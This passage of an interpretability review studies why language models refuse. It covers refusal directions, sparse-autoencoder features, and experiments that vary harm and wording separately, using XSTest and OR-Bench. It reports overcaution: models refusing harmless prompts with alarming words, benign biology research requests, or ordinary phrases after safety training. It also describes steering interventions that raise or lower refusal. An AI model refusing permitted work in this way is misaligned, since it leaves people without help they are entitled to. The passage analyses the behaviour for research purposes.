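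Kissane and colleagues suggest that an SAE, which has a limited number of features, does not learn one for something rare in its training text. Web text contains harmful words fairly often but few harmful instructions to an assistant. An SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better even when its activations came from the base model, so the text mattered more than whether the model had chat training. They tested one small model and trained only one SAE for each combination of text and model, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

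Yeo and colleagues found their harm features using SAEs that came from base models. They checked Gemma's SAEs by training them further on conversations, which raised the average cosine between the original refusal direction and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98. The original SAEs therefore captured most of the direction, but some of the harm features' apparent dependence on particular words could come from the text the SAEs were trained on. Repeating the suppression test with the retrained SAEs would show whether the harm features still respond to individual words when features for whole requests are available.

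## Varying harm and wording independently

An SAE feature that is active on harmful requests may respond to the harm or to the words people usually use when they ask for it. If harm and wording always change together in a set of prompts, further interventions on those prompts cannot show which one the feature responds to. Researchers can instead use prompts that include harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful requests that do not.

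### The two-by-two design

The simplest design of this kind crosses two properties of a request, whether it is harmful and whether its wording is alarming. Suppose a model refuses the four kinds of request at these invented rates:

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Benign | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Effect of harm | 55 points | 80 points | |

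"How do I kill a Python process?" belongs in the benign alarming cell. Replacing "kill" with "stop" moves it to the benign plain cell. A question about how to kill a person belongs in the harmful alarming cell. The harmful plain cell holds requests for comparable harm written without alarming words.

One-word pairs such as "bomb" and "model" compare the harmful, alarmingly worded cell with the benign, plainly worded one. Those cells differ by 90 points in the table, but a researcher can't tell from the pair alone how much of that difference comes from harm. With all four cells, the researcher can measure the effect of wording separately for harmful and benign requests.

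Wording seems to matter much less when the request is harmful, but part of that difference is a ceiling effect. A model that already refuses 85% of harmful plain requests has little room to refuse more. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), the effect of wording is 1.2 for harmful requests and 2.5 for benign ones, so the benign effect is about 2.1 times as large, down from 3.5 times. Harmful requests that the model sometimes answers are therefore the most useful for this design.

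*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a pre-registered test with this design. The second model refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming wording, 59% of harmful prompts with plain wording and 12% of benign prompts with alarming wording, so harm had a much larger effect on refusal than wording did.

Refusal rates alone cannot show how wording affects refusal. The 35-point effect in the benign row could arise because the wording triggers refusal directly or because it leads the model to misjudge the request as harmful.

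### XSTest and OR-Bench

Two public test sets supply most of the safe prompts that sound dangerous in this research. XSTest contains 250 of these, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. As *PsychoSafe* (2026) notes, the unsafe prompts share the surface templates of the safe ones, so the two groups differ more in harm than in form. The label "safe" is occasionally debatable. *CourtGuard* (2026) points to privacy questions, where the right answer can depend on whether the information is already public.

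OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) is much larger. According to Xue and colleagues, it has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, a smaller hard set that strong models still tend to refuse, and a set of toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. The hard set has 1,319 prompts and the toxic set has 655.

Neither collection pairs every alarming prompt with a plainly worded version of the same request. Researchers often take their benign, plainly worded prompts from a general dataset such as Alpaca, so these prompts also differ from the benign but alarming ones in topic, length and style.

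Refusal rates on these sets vary widely between recent models. In the table, the rates for the commercial models come from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), those for Qwen3.5-4B from Zhang and colleagues, and those for Qwen3.5-27B from *PsychoSafe*. The last two rows are for a model that *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) evaluated after safety training with fixed refusal texts.

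| Model | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OR-Bench, hard | 6.2% |
| Five other commercial models | OR-Bench, hard | 7.0–32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | OR-Bench, hard | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | XSTest, unsafe | 59.0% |
| Model trained on fixed refusals | XSTest, safe | 9.2% |
| Model trained on fixed refusals | XSTest, unsafe | 76.0% |

The figure for Opus 5 includes only refusals that the model wrote. A separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts, nearly three quarters of all unanswered prompts. No experiment on the chat model's activations could explain those blocks.

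The studies also used different judges. Across its larger pool of prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase matching but 20.9% by the judges' labels, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, phrase matching undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals, and uses filtered versions of OR-Bench (962 prompts) and XSTest (214 prompts).

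A low refusal rate on benign prompts with alarming wording does not show that a model can distinguish them from harmful ones. *PsychoSafe* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to refuse in a psychologically informed way. The model then refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, but its refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 59.0% to 17.0%.

Topic can trigger refusals, as alarming words can. Three models in *RefusalBench* (2026) refused more than half of the biology prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these benign prompts but 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to explain if its refusals depended only on each request's risk. In a two-by-two design that doesn't match topics, such an effect could look like an effect of harm or wording.

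### Cues that remain when the harm is removed

Alarming words are not the only surface features that can cause refusal. The harmless remainders that Xue and colleagues extracted from harmful training requests consist of ordinary events and phrases, yet a Llama-3 model refused most of them after safety training. How many it refused depended on whether the training also included benign requests with helpful answers:

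| Safety training | Harmless remainders refused | Loosest rewrites refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Harmful requests only | 100% | 96.4% |
| Harmful and benign requests | 71.4% | 45.4% |

After training on harmful requests alone, the model refused nearly everything in this test, so similarity to the training text hardly mattered. Training on the mixture made the model more selective, which revealed the difference between close and loose versions. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-2 with another training method. Training on harmful requests alone raised its refusal of the remainders from 22.2% to 94.7%, compared with 61.9% for the loosest rewrites.

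Comparing the same prompts before and after training provides good evidence that safety training created the refusals. The evidence about what happens inside the model is weaker. In a Llama-2 model trained only on harmful requests, refused harmless queries had activations more similar to those of the remainders than answered queries did. This would happen if training had linked ordinary phrases directly to refusal, but also if the trained model represented those phrases as signs of harm.

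GPT-4o produced the remainders, and Xue and colleagues kept one only if GPT-4o would answer it. In one case, GPT-4o changed a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents into one about retrieving them legally and securely. Such edits remove harmful words but also add reassuring ones. If the added words make refusal less likely, the experiment underestimates the effect of the phrases that stayed.

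### Single words and misjudged harm

Zhang and colleagues varied wording more precisely by crossing 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair matched a harm word with a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden", and the researchers appended each word to every prompt. They then compared the activations in a late layer, just before the answer:

D = activation with the harm word − activation with the neutral word

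The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the prompt itself and the oddity of a stray word at the end. They divided the 2,304 differences into four parts:

D = shared part + prompt part + word part + interaction

The shared part is the average of all the differences. The prompt and word parts are the typical deviations from that average for a particular prompt or word, and the interaction is what remains for each combination of the two. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part made up 30% of the squared length, the prompt part 32%, the word part 15% and the interaction 23%. Different harm words therefore change the activations in much the same way, although the size and direction of the change also depend on the prompt.

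At the word's position, 70 to 88% of the difference was specific to the word, and it barely predicted whether the model would refuse (a correlation of about 0.2). Just before the answer, the shift along the shared direction correlated at 0.65 with the change in refusal, on prompts and words not used to estimate the direction. Late MLPs wrote 73% of that shift, while direct attention to the word contributed 1%. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that later MLPs convert information from earlier in the network into refusal.

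The shared direction also affects refusal. Adding half of the average shift to prompts with neutral words raised refusal in Qwen3.5-4B by 8.6 percentage points, and subtracting it from prompts with harm words lowered refusal by 8.0 points. In all eight models, adding one and a half times the average shift to unmodified prompts raised refusal, by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

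A signal that appears just before the answer could be a judgment of harm or the refusal decision itself. To investigate how the words had their effect, Zhang and colleagues appended ten words with especially large shifts to 20 benign prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. These words raised refusal by 37 points more than neutral words did. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the appended word as part of what the user wanted.

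That result suggests misjudged harm, which can arise in two ways. A model might correctly represent a Python process as a program but still rate the request as dangerous because of the word "kill". Or it might misinterpret the request as one about harming something alive. The appended words seem to have worked mainly in the second way. However, Zhang and colleagues did not measure a harmfulness direction or hold one fixed, so they could not test whether the misinterpretation caused the refusals or only appeared in the model's explanation.

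These prompts may also no longer have been clearly benign. When a sexual or violent word follows an ordinary request, a careful human reader might wonder whether the word is part of the task, so some of the refusals could be reasonable responses to an ambiguous prompt.

### Grammatical form

Grammatical form is a cleaner surface feature in one respect, because changing it need not add any alarming vocabulary. Klerings and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on related, suspicious-sounding topics. All were imperatives, and a language model rewrote each in seven other forms. Their counts for Gemma-2-2B give another two-by-two table, with the seven forms averaged together:

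| | Imperative | Other forms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% refused | 86% refused |
| Benign, suspicious topic | 25% refused | 15% refused |

Imperatives increase refusal in both rows, but the imperative form alone is not enough to cause frequent refusals. Three larger models refused at most 1% of everyday imperative requests, compared with 10 to 35% of benign imperatives on suspicious topics.

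To find out what inside Gemma responds to form, Klerings and colleagues searched for SAE features upstream of refusal, as Lee and colleagues had done, but kept only those whose activity differed between imperatives and another form. They chose a feature in layer 5 with the automatic description "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". Then they added it to prompts that Gemma had answered:

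| Prompts Gemma had answered | Refused after adding the feature |
|---|---|
| Harmful, not imperative | 100% |
| Benign, not imperative | 49–66%, depending on the form |

Three random features, added at the same strength, made Gemma refuse an average of 18% of the harmful prompts. Adding features whose descriptions concern instructions had similar effects in two other models. Qwen2.5-7B refused 97% of harmful prompts and 58% of benign ones, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% and 44%, respectively.

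Klerings and colleagues describe the combined role of harmful meaning and form as a soft AND gate. The larger effect on harmful prompts fits this description. Suppressing the imperative feature on harmful imperatives also left most refusals in place, which fits because harmful meaning could still sustain them. But the natural refusal rates differ by 14 points in the harmful row and 10 in the benign row, so the two conditions look nearly additive there. A stronger test would add the imperative feature to everyday requests. If refusal needs some impression of harm, the model should still answer those requests. For everyday requests, Klerings and colleagues report only the refusal rates without steering.

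The researchers concluded that form affects refusal independently of harm because their probe's accuracy stayed steady across forms, but they ran the probe only on normal prompts, without the feature added. Adding the feature might cause refusal by making Gemma represent a request as more dangerous. This is more plausible because the researchers added the feature at whichever strength raised the refusal signal most, which could be several times the feature's normal maximum. Measuring harmfulness during steering would help to test this explanation.

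### When endorsement returns but refusal does not

Changing a message's form can also change what its speaker is committed to. A person who states a stereotype endorses it, while someone who asks whether it is true may not. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, studied this difference in Qwen3.5-VL-27B with text-only requests. They built 108 sets of three requests, each set based on a single harmful claim. One version stated the claim, another turned it into a question, and a third restored the endorsement without returning to the original sentence.

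The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the reaffirmed versions. It may be right to answer questions more readily than statements, because they differ in meaning. The reaffirmed versions are more informative because they are close in meaning to the statements. In 13 sets, the model refused only the statement, and in all 13 its reply to the reaffirmed version preserved and endorsed the claim.

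To find what still differed inside the model, Xu and colleagues took the activations at the last 21 token positions in layer 52 of 64, and calculated

m = activations for the statement − activations for the reaffirmed version.

Adding m to the run on the reaffirmed version makes those activations identical to the ones for the statement. Refusal returned in 12 of the 13 cases. They then split m into a part along the difference between statement and question, and the remainder:

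| Added to the reaffirmed version | Cases in which refusal returned |
|---|---|
| The whole difference, m | 12 of 13 |
| The part aligned with the statement–question difference | 11 of 13 |
| The remainder | 0 of 13 |
| Random directions of matched size | 0 of 13 |

The model's activations evidently keep a trace of the question form after the endorsement has returned, and that trace is enough to change the outcome. In 105 further sets, the question caused a drop along a refusal direction, and reaffirmation recovered only 63% of it.

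But layer 52 is late in the network, so the restored difference may be little more than the refusal decision. Another of their results supports this reading, since refusal returned in only one case when they removed the refusal direction's component from the effective part of m, at the last two positions. The experiment therefore shows that wording has a lasting effect on the refusal signal, but not whether the model judged the reaffirmed version to be as harmful as the statement. If the harmfulness representation had fully recovered while refusal had not, that would be strong evidence for a route to refusal that bypasses that representation. A partial recovery would suggest that the model had again misjudged the harm, this time by underestimating it.

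The 13 cases were also chosen because they showed the mismatch, but a check on other prompts is more encouraging. Xu and colleagues averaged m over the 13 cases and added the average to 15 new mismatches with different scenes. This restored refusal in 11 of them, while random directions restored it in at most two. Adding the average to 26 benign requests caused two new refusals.

### Changing the wording while harmfulness stays fixed

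None of these experiments changes the wording of benign requests while holding the harmfulness representation at its original value. Combining the two-by-two design with patching would do that. The treatment would be alarming wording instead of harm, and the mediator would be the component of the activations that represents harmfulness.

The invented model from the start of the section refuses 40% of benign alarming prompts and 5% of their plain versions. In noising, a researcher runs each alarming prompt but sets its harmfulness component to the value from the plain version. In denoising, the researcher runs the plain version with the value from the alarming prompt. Suppose noising cuts refusal from 40% to 12% and denoising raises it from 5% to 20%.

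| Wording | Harmfulness component from | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Alarming version | 40% |
| Alarming | Plain version (noising) | 12% |
| Plain | Alarming version (denoising) | 20% |
| Plain | Plain version | 5% |

The total effect of wording is 40 − 5 = 35 points. Under noising, 40 − 12 = 28 of those points, or 80%, pass through the harmfulness component. Denoising gives 20 − 5 = 15 points, or 43%, so the interaction is 28 − 15 = 13 points. Raising the estimate of harm has a larger effect in this model when the rest of the prompt is also alarming.

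If the component captures only harmfulness, misjudged harm is the main reason for this model's over-refusal. The remaining 12 − 5 = 7 points could come from a direct route, from harmfulness information that the component does not capture, or from chance. The 95% interval for a 7-point difference runs from about −4 to 18 points with 50 independent prompts in each condition, and from about 2 to 12 points with 200.

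Several further results would make a direct route more convincing:

- The 7 points should remain when the researcher patches a wider harmfulness subspace, at every token position and layer that carries it.
- The patched model should judge the alarming prompt as harmless as the plain one when asked about it, for example in the reply-inversion task.
- Changing a wording feature should change refusal even while the harmfulness component stays fixed. The imperative feature in Gemma is a good candidate, since Klerings and colleagues have already shown that it affects refusal.

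The same comparison works for harmful requests. If two versions of a request produce equal harmfulness values but the model refuses the more alarmingly worded one more often, the extra refusals must come from something else in the wording or from harmfulness that the measurement missed.

### Wording inside the harm direction

The 28 points might include a direct effect of wording, if the direction that supposedly encodes harmfulness also encodes alarming vocabulary.

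Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for harm and one for wording. The harm coordinate is 4 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones, and the wording coordinate is 3 for alarming requests and 0 for plain ones. The model's refusal score is the sum of the two. Alarming words then raise the refusal score without raising the harm coordinate, so the increase doesn't come from the model misjudging harm.

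Now suppose that 90% of the harmful requests in a dataset are alarming, but only 10% of the benign ones. The difference in means is

r = (4, 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1) = (4, 2.4).

A benign alarming request has the activation (0, 3), and its plain version has (0, 0). Patching along r gives the following result:

1. Scaled to length 1, r is about (0.86, 0.51).
2. The component of (0, 3) along it is about 1.54, while the plain version's component is 0.
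3. Replacing 1.54 with 0 changes the activation to about (−1.32, 2.21).
4. The refusal score falls from 3 to about 0.88, which is 71% of the way to the plain version's score of 0.

A researcher would conclude that 71% of the effect of wording passes through harmfulness, when the true figure is zero. The patch removed some of the wording signal and pushed the harm coordinate below any value it normally takes. A researcher would find it hard to interpret an estimate of 80% from a real experiment without ruling out these problems.

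Balancing the data solves the problem in this example. A researcher can calculate the harm difference separately for alarming and plain requests and average the two:

r = ½ [(harmful alarming − benign alarming) + (harmful plain − benign plain)]

Each term is the average activation in one cell. The effect of wording cancels within each bracket, so r = (4, 0), and patching along r leaves the benign alarming activation unchanged. This calculation requires the harmful plain cell, which collections of harmful prompts are least likely to fill. Balancing removes only the wording differences that the researcher has identified, so a direction balanced for violent vocabulary may still reflect differences in grammatical form or topic.

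### Rewriting that changes the harm

Filling the four cells usually means rewriting requests, and a rewrite can change the harm by accident. Removing an alarming word from a harmful request may make it vaguer or less serious. If the model then refuses less often, it may be responding correctly to a smaller harm. Adding a word may increase the harm if it gives the request a second meaning. Even changing the grammatical form can affect what kind of answer the user is asking for.

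An automatic rewriter is especially likely to introduce errors of this kind because the language model doing the rewriting has its own safety training. The model Klerings and colleagues used sometimes refused to paraphrase harmful requests, so they allowed it up to five attempts and rewrote the remaining test prompts by hand.

Human raters can judge the harm of each version without seeing the model's response, and the researcher can then discard pairs whose ratings differ. Testing several rewrites of each request would show whether an effect depends on one particular wording. Editing an unimportant part of the prompt would show how much refusal changes just because the prompt was edited.

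Instead of rewriting prompts, researchers can sort existing ones by whether they contain alarming words from a fixed list. This avoids changing the harm through editing, but the alarming and plain prompts are different requests and may not be equally harmful. Taking both from the same dataset helps, though the ratings are still necessary.
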